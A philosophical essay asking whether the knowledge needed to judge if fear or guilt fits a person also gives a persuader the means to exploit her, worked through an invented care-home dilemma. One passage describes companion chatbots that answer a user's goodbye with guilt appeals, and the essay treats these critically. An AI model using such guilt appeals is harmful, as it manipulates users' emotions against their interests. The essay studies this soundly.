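# Judging Whether an Emotion Fits and the Power to Manipulate

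## The dilemma and the ideas behind it

Emotional persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes, feels or does by arousing an emotion such as fear, guilt or hope. Doctors, relatives, preachers and advertisers all practise it, and conversational AI systems can too. Few people think it is always wrong. On a common view, an appeal to fear is fair when there is something to be afraid of and manipulative when there is not, and the same goes for guilt. This view is difficult to apply safely because judging whether guilt is in order requires knowing what a person has done, what she promised and what she cares about, and a persuader who knows those things also knows how to pressure her.

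In an invented case, Maya is deciding whether to move her father into a care home. She promised her mother, who has since died, that she would keep him at home, and she has done so for six years. She blames herself easily and is easiest to sway late at night. She talks the decision over with an adviser, who might be a cousin, a social worker or a chatbot. The adviser could appeal to her guilt, by reminding her of the promise, or to her fear, by asking what happens if her father falls while she is asleep. Either emotion could also favor the opposite choice, because she might feel guilty that he gets less care than he needs, or fear how strangers would treat him. So the adviser has at least four possible appeals, and some may be fair and others not.

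### What it is for an emotion to fit

Fear presents a thing as dangerous, and guilt presents something one did as wrong. An emotion fits when its object really is the way the emotion presents it. *The good fit* (Yao, 2023) traces the current use of this idea to the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who compared the fit of an emotion to the truth of a belief. Both depend on whether the state of mind gets the world right.

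Whether an emotion fits depends on its strength as well as its kind. In *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, Mason sets out a proportionality condition, on which an emotion of a given strength fits only if its object merits that emotion to a matching degree. Someone who feels slightly ashamed of a very shameful act has the right emotion but too little of it. Maya may have some reason for guilt if she breaks her promise after keeping it for six years, but a pang of guilt could fit even if months of self-reproach would not.

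Mason also argues that an emotion's strength includes how hard it pushes a person to act, as well as how grave it makes its object look. Fear pushes people towards safety, and guilt pushes them towards making amends. In one of Mason's examples, a man correctly sees a thing as mildly dangerous, but his fear is out of proportion because he cannot take his mind off it and is desperate to get away. On Mason's account, a fitting emotion needs both an accurate picture of its object and a push that the right kind of reasons support. This matters for persuasion because a persuader is usually trying to produce the push. Maya's fear would not fit if an adviser described the risk of a fall accurately but worked her into such urgency that she signed the forms that night.

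Knowing the risks is also not enough to tell whether fear fits. D'Arms explains why in *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, an interview with Scarantino (2016). A person can choke on a cherry, but it would be odd to call cherries dangerous. A danger has to be likely enough and bad enough, and D'Arms doubts that anyone could say how likely or how bad without asking what it makes sense to fear. People can agree on the odds of concussion from heading a football and still disagree about whether the game is dangerous for children. Maya and her adviser might likewise agree on the chance that her father will fall this winter but disagree about whether it makes sense to fear it.

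### Fitting emotions that are unhelpful or unkind

People can easily confuse whether an emotion fits with other things they want from it. D'Arms and Jacobson called one such confusion the "moralistic fallacy": inferring that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel it. In the interview, D'Arms says that a good friend should perhaps not laugh at a cruel joke about a friend, but that this has no bearing on whether the joke is funny. Similarly, a nurse cleaning a young soldier's disfiguring wound should not feel disgust, for the soldier's sake, but the wound is still disgusting. Yao recalls another example from the original paper, in which a widowed parent may have to hold back grief to spare the children, even though the death is still sad.

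Self-interest is as irrelevant to fit as morality is. Mason imagines a demon who will torture you unless you admire something that is not admirable. Admiring it would then be very useful to you, but the threat would not make it admirable.

Suppose that breaking the promise really would wrong Maya's mother in some small way, so that a little guilt fits. It may still be unkind to bring it up at one in the morning, when Maya can do nothing except lie awake. Her friends may be right that guilt will not help, but that does not show that she has nothing to feel guilty about. An adviser who is sure that the care home is the best choice may find that terror would persuade her fastest, but the good result would not make the terror fit. Fit is therefore at most one requirement for a decent emotional appeal, since an appeal that meets it can still be cruel or badly timed.

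Yao does not accept so clean a separation. She argues that no one can theorise about the fit of emotions in a morally neutral way, because people come to feel the right things only by seeing, and caring about, what is good. On that view, to call an emotion fitting is already to endorse it morally. D'Arms and Jacobson replied to an older version of this idea. They argued that a brave soldier in a battle that must not be lost may feel no fear, although the battle is fearsome, so what a virtuous person feels cannot be the measure of what fits. According to *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they still deny that virtue provides a standard of fit. Yao does grant that the bad effects of an emotion, or a duty not to feel it, do not change whether it is accurate, and Maya's case requires only this narrower point. But if Yao is right about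 the rest, the adviser needs some moral understanding, as well as the facts, to see whether Maya's guilt fits.

### Why a persuader may appeal to emotion at all

In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, the philosopher Dow (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue against asking persuaders to leave emotion out and offer only reasons, even though that might avoid all these questions. Dow starts from two claims that both seem right. The first, PROPRIETY, is that persuasion should work by giving people grounds that help to justify what the speaker wants them to accept. The second, ANTI-AUSTERITY, is that persuasion need not be dispassionate. The two seem hard to combine because many people suspect that stirring up an emotion moves an audience without justifying anything.

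Dow's main example is the speech Sojourner Truth, a campaigner for women's rights, gave at a women's convention in Akron, Ohio, in 1851. She told her audience that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped as much as any man, and she made fun of men who feared that women would take more than their share. The speech invites admiration, then indignation, then ridicule. Hardly anyone would say she should have made her case without appealing to these feelings. Dow adds that a ban on feeling would favour white middle-class men, who tend to argue more coolly, over people with less privilege.

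Dow explains that emotions can supply premises. Truth gives her listeners facts about women's work, and these facts justify admiration. Admiration for people whom the law treats as inferior justifies indignation, which supports the conclusion that no one should oppose votes for women. Dow holds that such a chain justifies its conclusion only if the listener draws the inference, each premise contributes some justification, and the listener believes the premises are true or likely rather than merely imagining them. Any emotion in the chain must therefore rest on good grounds. Dow's other example is the prophet Jonah, who warned the people of Nineveh that destruction was coming. The weaker their reasons for believing this, the weaker their justification for acting on their fear.

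The emotion adds no evidence of its own here. In an example Dow borrows from the philosopher Michael Brady, a bull's sharp horns and rapid approach are reasons to think it dangerous, but one's fear of the bull is not a further reason. Dow concludes that whether an emotional appeal is legitimate depends on the grounds the speaker provides for the emotion.

Maya's adviser could meet this standard. If her father gets up at night, the stairs are steep, and no one would hear him fall, these facts justify fear, and the fear supports doing something about his safety at night. If the adviser has invented the night-time wandering, both the fear and the conclusion are unfounded. Dow admits that only empirical work could show whether audiences reason in this way, so his account explains how emotional persuasion can be proper without establishing how often it is.

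His standard also differs slightly from fit. Suppose a doctor mixes up two patients' files and tells Maya that her father has a failing heart. What she has been told justifies her fear, but the fear does not fit, because her father's heart is healthy. An honest adviser has to rely on evidence to judge whether an emotion fits, and will sometimes be wrong.

### Which emotional appeals manipulate

If some emotional appeals are proper, a definition of manipulation should identify the improper ones. Philosophers have often described manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows how hard it is to turn that phrase into a definition.

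If manipulation is defined as influence that bypasses reason, a literal reading covers only influences that involve no deliberation, such as subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it. This leaves out guilt trips, which their targets think about a great deal. (Defining manipulation as hidden influence has a similar problem, since guilt trips are seldom hidden.) A looser reading, which covers any influence that is not itself rational, is too broad. It would count graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body as manipulation, along with dressing up for a job interview. One can repair the definition by allowing that emotions are part of reason, so that appeals to them do not automatically bypass it. But then one has to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to settle.

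The same gap appears in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. It defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, and it permits Claude to appeal to emotions in ways that are "accurate and relevant". That phrase largely determines which emotional appeals are acceptable, because an adviser who had only the clause about rational agency would not know whether to mention Maya's promise.

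A different account fills the gap. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings, and defines manipulation as the attempt to move someone's levers away from them. A belief should be true, and an emotion should be appropriate to the situation. When Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, stirs up Othello's jealousy of a faithful wife, he manipulates him, because the jealousy rests on a falsehood. The account also explains why no list of forbidden techniques will do. Describing starving children in vivid detail, so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight, is moral persuasion. The same skill in description, used to produce an emotion the speaker thinks misplaced, is manipulation. What counts is the direction of the push. (Noggle measures direction by the persuader's own view of the ideal; others use a different standard.)

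Noggle adds a second ideal, that emotions should direct attention to what matters for the decision at hand. This ideal explains the word "relevant" in Anthropic's rule. In one example, Jill is worried about losing her job. Her partner Jack brings up the lay-offs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because Jill gives in more easily when she is anxious. Her anxiety may fit her job situation, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. An adviser who got Maya thinking about her own health scare to rush her decision about her father would be doing what Jack did, unless her health affected how long she could go on caring for him.

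This account does not cover everything people call manipulation. Nagging, charm and peer pressure need not produce any faulty emotion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and some philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of pressure instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. For guilt and fear, however, the idea of an ideal is more useful for identifying manipulation than "bypassing reason", which gives no usable answer. A guilt trip is manipulative because it produces guilt that is out of place or too strong.

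### The argument

In this argument, to "exploit" a person means to influence her through pressure that works whether or not the emotion it arouses fits. "Personal knowledge" means what a persuader knows about one person's values, history, stakes and dispositions.

1. An emotional appeal is legitimate only if the emotion it arouses fits the person's situation.
2. A persuader needs personal knowledge to judge whether an emotion fits the person's situation.
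3. Any personal knowledge that is enough for judging fit is also enough for exploiting the person.
4. Therefore every persuader is either unable to judge whether an emotional appeal to that person is legitimate, or able to exploit that person.

The conclusion follows by cases, since the adviser either knows enough about Maya to judge whether her guilt would fit or does not. An adviser who does not know enough cannot tell whether an appeal to her guilt meets the condition in premise 1, even if the appeal happens to be legitimate. An adviser who does know enough has, by premise 3, the means to exploit her.

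The second half of the conclusion concerns an ability, so it does not imply that the knowledgeable adviser has done anything wrong. Premise 1 states only a necessary condition, so an appeal that fits may still be objectionable because it is cruel or irrelevant.

Premise 3 is the strongest claim of the three. Maya's promise and her six years of care bear on whether guilt fits, while her habit of blaming herself and her weakness late at night look more like facts about what will move her. An adviser who knew all of this could clearly exploit her. But according to premise 3, the facts needed to judge fit would be enough by themselves, even if the adviser never learned about the late nights.

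To avoid the dilemma, a persuader must be able to tell whether an emotional appeal to Maya is legitimate, reliably enough to act on, but lack the means to exploit her. Since the argument is valid, this is possible only if at least one premise is false. Perhaps an appeal can be legitimate without fitting, or an adviser can judge fit without learning much about Maya, or what the adviser must learn isn't enough to exploit her.

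Two easier responses don't resolve the dilemma. The adviser could give up emotional appeals and offer Maya only figures about falls and the price of care. The adviser would then never need to judge whether an emotion fits, but would lose the kind of persuasion that Dow defends and couldn't tell Maya that some of her fear is warranted. Or the adviser could know everything about her but be too decent, or too closely supervised, to misuse it. Maya might reasonably settle for that, but the adviser would still be able to exploit her, and her safety would depend on the decency or the supervision.

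## What a persuader must know to tell whether fear or guilt fits

According to premise 2, a persuader needs personal knowledge to judge whether an emotion fits. But an adviser could look up public statistics on falls among people her father's age, and learn that his stairs are steep and his balance is poor, without learning anything about Maya herself. Premise 2 holds only if judging whether her emotion fits also requires some fact about Maya. Whether it does differs for fear and guilt, because the two emotions fit under different conditions.

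### The conditions of fear

Fear of a thing fits when the thing is dangerous, the harm is likely enough to take seriously, and the person has something to lose. Whether fear fits also depends on what she can do about the danger.

Public facts often settle whether there is a danger. The thesis *Manipulation and Influence* contrasts someone who is terrified of all spiders, however small, with someone who finds a deadly spider in their bed. Terror makes sense in the second case, and anyone who knew about spiders could say so without knowing anything else about the two people.

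An adviser usually needs more local knowledge to estimate how likely the harm is. The adviser could start from the general rate of falls and adjust it for the father's balance, his medicines and the stairs. Maya would probably have to supply these details, though they are not about her. A few facts about Maya also matter. For example, the danger is greater if she sleeps too heavily to hear him fall, because he could lie on the floor until morning.

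What a person stands to lose depends partly on what she cares about. Noggle proposes a general rule that negative emotions such as fear are appropriate for someone who wants something to be true and believes that it is false or unlikely. This is too strict for fear, since one can reasonably fear a harm that will probably not happen, but it seems right to tie fear to a want. The closing of a village church may be a grave loss to one resident but not to her neighbor. An adviser can assume that Maya wants her father to be safe, because few people would look after a parent for six years without wanting that. But suppose the adviser warned her that if she chose the care home, she would lose the family house or her father's good opinion. How much she had to fear would then depend on how much she valued the house or his opinion, which the adviser could not simply assume.

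Maya's options matter because they change the size of the danger. If an alarm and a stair gate would prevent most falls, she has less to fear than the statistics alone would indicate. Her options also affect how strongly her fear should move her to act. Urgency at one in the morning makes little sense if nothing useful can happen before the social worker's office opens. Fear can still fit when someone has no options, as it does for passengers on a failing aircraft. What Maya can do depends on her money, her job and whether anyone in the family would help, and an adviser cannot look these up.

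### The conditions of guilt

Guilt fits only if the person was responsible for a wrong, and how much guilt fits depends on the value they violated and any amends they have made. Maya has not broken her promise yet, so an adviser who appeals to her guilt has to judge whether guilt would fit if she broke it.

Knowing that it's usually wrong to break a promise isn't enough to tell whether Maya would be breaking one. That depends on what she said. She may have promised to keep her father at home only for as long as she could manage, and she may not be able to manage any longer. Her mother may have later released her from the promise, or may have extracted it when Maya could hardly have refused.

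Whether guilt fits depends on history even in ordinary cases, as one of Noggle's examples shows. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese, and Hansel sulks so that Gretel will feel sorry for him and give way. They have agreed to take turns, and he chose last time, so his disappointment deserves little weight and Gretel has nothing to feel guilty about. Someone watching from the next table would see only a disappointed man and a friend getting her way.

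Whether guilt fits also depends on responsibility. If Maya's father now needs two people to lift him, she cannot keep the promise alone, and regret may fit better than guilt. Noggle makes a related point about anger. Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness or regret is appropriate. To see that anger would not fit, one needs to know that Mary had no choice, which is a fact about Mary, not Peter. Unlike anger and fear, guilt is about the conduct of the person who feels it, so the facts that decide whether it fits are nearly always about the person being persuaded.

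The value Maya would breach and the amends she has made are also facts about her own life. She may be the only living person who heard the promise, and she might think of it as a debt to her mother, or as a kindness to a dying woman that was never meant to bind her for ever. Six years of care have surely discharged some of whatever she owed, but an outsider would find it hard to say how much. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a general reason: people are likely to know more about their own lives than outsiders, who often lack critical information.

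### Judging how strong the emotion should be

An adviser who has judged that some guilt would fit must still judge how much. That requires more detail about the same conditions, such as how solemn the promise was and how heavily the care has burdened her. It also requires predicting what the appeal will do, which takes a different kind of knowledge.

Noggle describes a case in which Smith makes Jones very angry. Noggle says that to decide whether Smith manipulated Jones, one would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his own actions to affect that anger. Noggle uses the case to show how hard it is for an observer to detect manipulation, but a conscientious adviser needs accurate answers to the same questions about Maya: how guilty she should feel, how guilty she feels now, and how much guilt mentioning the promise would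 add.

The same reminder could give one person a passing pang of guilt and leave another, who blames herself easily, miserable for weeks. Because Premise 1 is about the emotion an appeal arouses, an adviser who knew exactly how much guilt Maya deserved to feel could still violate Premise 1 by arousing too much. The adviser can judge whether a given amount of guilt fits without knowing Maya's temperament, but not whether a particular appeal to her will produce that amount. A careful adviser therefore needs to know about her habit of blaming herself to avoid saying too much, although this fact at first seemed useful only to someone who wanted to pressure her.

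### Whose standard counts

All of this depends on there being a right answer to how guilty Maya should feel, and Noggle is not sure there is one. Reasonable people disagree about whether an occasion calls for anger or mere annoyance, or for shame or mere regret, and nobody has a procedure for settling such disputes. In defining manipulation, he therefore considers measuring an emotion against an objective ideal, the target's belief about what is ideal for her, or the persuader's belief about what is ideal for the target. He chooses the persuader's belief.

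The choice of standard greatly affects how much an adviser has to know. Under an objective standard, the adviser needs the facts about the promise, Maya's freedom to keep it and her years of care. Under Maya's own standard, the adviser needs to know how guilty Maya thinks she ought to feel, which no public fact can show. This standard is also awkward in her case, because she blames herself easily and may believe that a good daughter would be consumed by guilt. An adviser who made her wretched would then be bringing her closer to her own ideal. Under the persuader's standard, the adviser doesn't need to know anything about Maya. The adviser needs only an opinion, however thinly supported, about how guilty she should feel, and has only to check whether the appeal aims at more guilt than that.

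Noggle gives two reasons for preferring the persuader's standard. The first is a parallel with lying. Someone who asserts what she does not believe is lying even if it happens to be true, and Noggle thinks manipulation should likewise depend on what the manipulator believes. Otherwise a person could tell you something she took to be true and relevant and still count as manipulating you. The second is that a persuader may not know what is really appropriate for another person, or what that person thinks is appropriate. Under either rival standard, people would therefore often manipulate without knowing it, and there is little point in forbidding people to do what they cannot tell they are doing. This second reason assumes something close to premise 2, namely that persuaders often cannot tell which emotions are right for someone else.

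The drawback of Noggle's choice is that sincere people cannot manipulate, however wrong they are. A racist who stirs up racial fear because he honestly believes it is warranted does not count as a manipulator. Noggle condemns him for his racism instead, and thinks he might even be worse than a cynic who only pretends to share the fear. When the philosopher Gillian Brock objected with the case of a sincere advertiser, Noggle replied that the advertiser is not manipulating, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying.

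Jason Hanna takes the objective side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges manipulation by whether the state of mind the persuader induces is actually faulty, whatever the persuader thinks of it. Anne Barnhill holds that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point, so ordinary usage can't settle the question.

One of Barnhill's examples shows why people's judgments waver. The philosopher Klenk quotes it in *(Online) Manipulation* to show that manipulation can happen in the open, but it also tests Noggle's view. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and he tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he believes she should. She cancels the trip. Most people would call this a guilt trip, and Barnhill treats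 it as plain manipulation. But on Noggle's account, Mike has not manipulated his daughter as long as he isn't trying to make her feel guiltier than he thinks she should. By an objective standard, whether he manipulated her depends on whether she would really wrong her parents by going. That depends largely on whether New York is as dangerous as Mike thinks, which he could have looked up.

Under Barnhill's definition of manipulation, the influence must also make the target fall short of the ideal in a way that typically does not serve the target's interests, or probably does not in the present context. To apply this definition, Mike would also need some idea of what the holiday was worth to Janice.

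Noggle's standard may also demand more than it seems to. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, points out that Noggle leaves it unclear whether persuaders must try at all to put themselves in the target's place before deciding what is ideal for her. Werner argues that an account centered on the persuader cannot both treat the validity of the persuader's beliefs about the target as irrelevant and say how far the persuader must identify with her in a way that makes the account plausible and definite. If the account did require an adviser to see the decision from Maya's side, the adviser would have to learn something of her history and values, and so would need most of the personal knowledge that Noggle's standard seemed to make unnecessary.

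Noggle may be right about the word "manipulation", but that doesn't affect premise 2. Suppose Maya's mother released her from the promise, and an adviser who doesn't know this sincerely urges her to keep it. On Noggle's account, the adviser isn't manipulating Maya, but she still suffers guilt that doesn't fit. The adviser's clear conscience is evidence about the adviser's intentions, whereas premise 2 concerns what the adviser can find out about Maya.

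### Persuaders who do not care about reasons

On Klenk's account, sincerity about the emotion is not enough to avoid manipulation either. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A persuader manipulates if she wants someone to do, think or feel something and does not care whether her method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk compares this to bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Because many manipulators plan with great care, "careless" is misleading, and Klenk speaks of indifference instead in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024).

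Klenk and Noggle disagree about an adviser who thinks Maya deserves some guilt but brings up the promise only because guilt works on her. Noggle does not consider this manipulation as long as the adviser aims at no more guilt than seems appropriate. Klenk does, because the adviser would have said the same thing whether or not it helped Maya see a reason. The two accounts agree more often about people who are merely ignorant. If an adviser who is mistaken about Maya's past mentions the promise to help her see what she owes, the adviser is not indifferent to her reasons.

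Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a stricter version of the account. It requires both that the method would reveal reasons and that the persuader would have chosen another method if it did not. Read literally, this counts the sincere racist as a manipulator, since there are no good reasons for racial fear that his stories could reveal. It would also count the well-meaning adviser as one if Maya's mother had released Maya from her promise. Klenk adds that what good influence requires depends on the attributes of the person one is trying to influence. To be sure of passing this version of the test, an adviser would again need to know a good deal about Maya.

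The weaker version does not require a persuader to know Maya's reasons in advance. A persuader who cares whether she sees them can, for instance, ask her what she promised and let her judge what follows from it.

Klenk also describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents, expecting their anger to win him support among his base and undecided voters. Anger at sexist remarks is reasonable, so the emotion fits, yet he seems to be manipulating the people who feel it. This example is compatible with premise 1, which makes fit necessary but not sufficient for a legitimate appeal. However, it counts against premise 2. The politician doesn't need to know any of his opponents personally to see that anger would fit, because his own public remarks make it fit.

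### Appeals that need little personal knowledge

A persuader can judge fear in the same way as that anger when the harm is severe and nearly everyone wants to avoid it. Noggle mentions in passing that fear makes people pay attention to a tornado coming towards them. A neighbor who shouts a warning has to know where the tornado is heading and that someone is in its path, but can assume that person wants to live. It is also hard to be too frightened of a tornado, so the neighbor can ignore differences of temperament that would matter a great deal in a conversation about a care home. There are exceptions, such as someone already safe in a shelter, but the warning is reliable enough to act on.

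Much persuasion of crowds depends on the same sort of assumptions. Klenk argues that someone can put up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine without being manipulative, even if they don't care about the ends of everyone who walks past. Similarly, a poster about an infectious disease can arouse fitting fear in people its designer knows nothing about. But it can be based only on what those people have in common, so it will frighten some readers who are immune and fail to frighten others who are in special danger. Nobody could correct this without learning about individuals.

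A persuader can find out even more easily that an emotion does not fit, because knowing that one of the conditions for fitting fails is enough. *Manipulation and Influence* uses the philosopher Claudia Mills's example of a candidate who exaggerates the economic decline that would follow a rival's victory. If the rival's plans would do some damage but could not wreck the economy, terror is out of proportion for practically all of the candidate's listeners. The candidate can know this just by understanding the plans, even when speaking to millions of strangers.

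Guilt is harder to judge without personal knowledge, but one kind of guilt may fit no one. Some companion chatbots answer a user's goodbye with an appeal to guilt, as if she were abandoning them. An argument by the philosopher Pruss (2026), in *AI and emotion*, bears on this. He imagines a pill that produces the warm glow of having done something selfless. He thinks it would be wrong to take the pill without having done anything selfless, even for someone who knew the feeling was false. He concludes that one should not deliberately induce morally important emotions where they are inapt. He argues that gratitude, resentment and the feeling of being someone's friend are apt only as reactions to persons, and that chatbots are not persons. In his view, it is therefore wrong to tune a chatbot so that users feel it cares about them, even though any sensible user knows that it does not.

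Pruss does not discuss guilt, and his argument does not automatically extend to it, because people can feel guilty about neglecting a garden or breaking a resolution even when no other person has suffered. But guilt at leaving a chatbot involves seeing the chatbot as someone the user has let down. If it has no feelings or interests, the guilt does not fit, because there is nobody to let down. Someone who thinks that chatbots might have interests could reject this, but would still need a further argument to show that ending a conversation wrongs the chatbot. This disagreement is about chatbots, so the company that designs the farewell can settle on an answer without knowing anything about the user.

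Pruss distinguishes disapproval of a real act from the hypothetical disapproval we feel towards a character on stage, and suggests that the two feel different. A user who treats her chatbot as a character in a story might feel only hypothetical guilt on leaving it, and there need not be anything wrong with that. Telling whether she sees the chatbot that way requires knowing something about her. How she sees it affects whether she feels real guilt, but doesn't make real guilt fitting.

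### What is left of premise 2

Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about every emotional appeal. With little or no personal knowledge, a persuader can tell that fear fits a grave danger that threatens almost anyone, and can often tell that an emotion does not fit.

The premise is more plausible for the four appeals Maya's adviser could make. The fear that her father will fall while she sleeps is most like the tornado example. The adviser can tell that some fear fits from a few facts about him and the house, and the safe assumption that she loves him. Whether the fear that strangers will treat him badly fits depends mainly on the care home's record, much of which inspectors may have published. In both cases the adviser needs to know more about Maya to judge how strong her fear should be, or how strong a given warning would make it.

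To judge the appeals to guilt, an adviser needs personal knowledge from the start. No inspector's report could show whether moving her father would break the promise, or how far six years of care have fulfilled it. Whether she should feel guilty that he gets less care at home than he needs depends on what she could reasonably have done for him in those years with the money, time and help she had. An adviser might rule out one of these appeals on a single fact, but it would have to be a fact about her history, such as that she never made the promise.

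A defensible version of premise 2 is therefore narrower. A persuader needs personal knowledge to judge that guilt fits, but needs it to judge that fear fits only when the stakes or the right strength of fear vary from person to person. An adviser who knew nothing about Maya could still warn her about the stairs, but could not tell her whether she would have anything to feel guilty about.

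## Whether the same knowledge is enough to exploit a person

To judge whether guilt would fit Maya, an adviser has to learn what she promised, whether she can still keep her word, and how much her six years of care have already repaid. According to premise 3, this knowledge also gives the adviser the means to exploit her, even without knowing that she blames herself easily or gives in late at night. The idea behind the premise, that whoever knows how to protect a thing also knows how to harm it, goes back at least to Plato.

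### The guard, the orator and the doctor

In Plato's *Republic*, Polemarchus tells Socrates that justice means helping friends and harming enemies, and that in peacetime a just man is most useful for keeping money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, and that the person who knows best how to ward off a disease also knows best how to pass it on without getting caught. A general who guards his own army well is also good at stealing the enemy's plans. Socrates concludes that a skilled guardian of anything is also a skilled thief of it, so the just man, as an expert in guarding money, is a kind of thief. Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

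Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, notes that Plato intended the fallacy, and that Aristotle answered it by distinguishing a faculty from a habit. Being able to steal does not make someone a thief. Without the step from ability to habit, Socrates still has a claim about ability, which is all that premise 3 concerns. But even that claim holds only when guarding and stealing require the same knowledge. The disease example is convincing because someone who knows how an illness spreads can use that knowledge to stop it or to start it. The boxing example is weaker, since a fighter may be quick to see a punch coming and still throw feeble ones. Similarly, a guard who knows the combination of a safe can rob it, but one who knows only which visitors have permission to go upstairs probably can't.

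Plato's *Phaedrus* is closer to Maya's case because it is about persuasion. Socrates describes rhetoric as an art of leading souls with words, in private company as much as in court. He says a master of it can make the same thing look just on one occasion and unjust on another. He then argues that a deceiver must know the truth, because a deceiver leads people by small steps from one thing to another that resembles it, and so needs to know accurately which things are alike.

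Later in the dialogue, Plato adds that a speaker must know the various kinds of soul and which speeches persuade each, recognize which kind of person is in front of him, and know when to speak and when to keep quiet. Plato compares him to a doctor, who must know not only which drugs warm people, cool them or make them vomit, but also whom to give them to, when, and how much. Maya's adviser needs the same knowledge about reminders of the promise.

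Yunis (2005), in *Eros in Plato's Phaedrus and the Shape of Greek Rhetoric*, points out that Plato requires the expert speaker to know the truth but not to speak it. Plato's account of rhetoric allows a speaker to use this knowledge for corrupt or destructive ends, and Yunis thinks Socrates does so himself in his first speech in the *Phaedrus*.

In *Deception and Knowledge in the Phaedrus*, Moore (2013) argues that Socrates never proves that a deceiver must know the truth. Moore separates "audience knowledge", or knowing what one's listeners believe, from "objective knowledge", or knowing how things really are. Someone who only wants to persuade people needs audience knowledge alone, while someone who wants to persuade them for their benefit needs both. Socrates reaches his conclusion by shifting, without giving a reason, from resemblances that listeners will accept to resemblances that really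 exist. Moore thinks Socrates does this on purpose, and so deceives Phaedrus in exactly the way he is describing.

Moore's distinction counts against premise 3. If a deceiver relies on audience knowledge, an adviser could know what Maya owes her mother without knowing what would persuade Maya. With guilt, though, people tend to acquire both kinds of knowledge together. Maya knows that she made the promise, so an adviser who learns of it learns both a fact about her past and something she believes.

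In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle explains why one skill can serve opposite ends. A hot thing can only heat, but a doctor can produce either health or disease, because medicine is an account of health, and the same account explains the lack of it. Aristotle adds that this kind of knowledge cannot produce an effect by itself. If it did, it would produce opposite effects at the same time, which is impossible, so desire or will must determine which one the doctor produces.

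*Rational Powers and Knowledge of Counterparts in Aristotle* (2026) defends a more modest reading of these passages. On this reading, anyone who knows what health is also knows what disease is, because disease is a lack of health. But to bring about either one in a particular patient, the doctor must also want to and must work out how. By analogy, an adviser who knows how much guilt Maya deserves also knows how much would be too much. A manipulator could use that knowledge to decide how much guilt to make her feel, but he would still have to work out what to say to her to produce it.

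### Emotional skill in kind and unkind people

Psychologists have tested a version of Aristotle's claim that how people use a skill depends on what they desire. Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011), in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, studied "emotion-regulation knowledge", or knowing how best to change one's emotions so that a situation turns out well. They predicted that this knowledge would make kind people kinder and selfish people more harmful.

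The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* describes two studies. In one, participants filled in a survey about their moral identity, meaning how central treating others with kindness and compassion was to their sense of self. They then played a game in which each person chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a player's chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a stronger moral identity behaved better towards the group, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotion.

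The other study measured Machiavellianism with questions such as whether people agreed that anyone who completely trusts others is asking for trouble. Participants also reported how they behaved at work, including whether they had ever publicly embarrassed someone. More Machiavellian people were more likely to report treating their coworkers badly, and again the link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions. Côté concluded that "emotional intelligence is not character".

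These results fit Aristotle's view that a person's aims decide what a skill does, but they are only indirect evidence for premise 3. They are correlations, and the workplace results depend on what people were willing to admit about themselves. The skill also concerned the participants' own emotions, and a Machiavellian who can calm his own guilt may find it easier to be cruel without understanding his victim any better. The Association for Psychological Science mentions an earlier finding that is more relevant to Maya, that bullies are good at identifying what causes other people's emotions. A bully who knows what will upset someone doesn't need to know whether she has good reason to be upset.

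Later researchers used other measures, and their results support the finding only in part. Nagler, Reiter and colleagues surveyed 594 people for *Is there a "dark intelligence"?* and found that narcissism and psychopathy affected how closely facets of emotional intelligence went with emotional manipulation. Their summary mentions no such effect for Machiavellianism, the trait Côté and colleagues had measured. Davis and Nichols (2016) reviewed the wider literature in *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?* and concluded that the harmful effects were often indirect and depended on qualities the person already had. *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and the Dark Triad Personality Traits* (2019), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of −0.29 between emotional intelligence and Machiavellianism. Emotionally skilled Machiavellians are therefore rarer than they would be if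 the two traits were unrelated. This is compatible with the original result, which concerned how such people behave, not how common they are.

### Better information for any aim

The statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem that seems to support premise 3 directly. In his framework, the world is in one of several possible states, and an "experiment" is anything that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. A decision problem is a set of actions and the loss each would bring in each state. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first can achieve any pattern of expected losses they could achieve using the second.

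Blackwell showed that an experiment is more informative in this sense whenever it is "sufficient" for the other, meaning that the other's results could be reproduced by adding random noise that doesn't depend on the true state to its own. He also proved the converse for problems with two states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) contains a proof that covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

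Only the first half of the theorem matters for Maya. It holds because a person with better information can always scramble it and then act as a less informed person would. Better information therefore never lowers the best expected result available to her. This is true whatever she wants, so it applies to a cynical seller as much as to a kind adviser.

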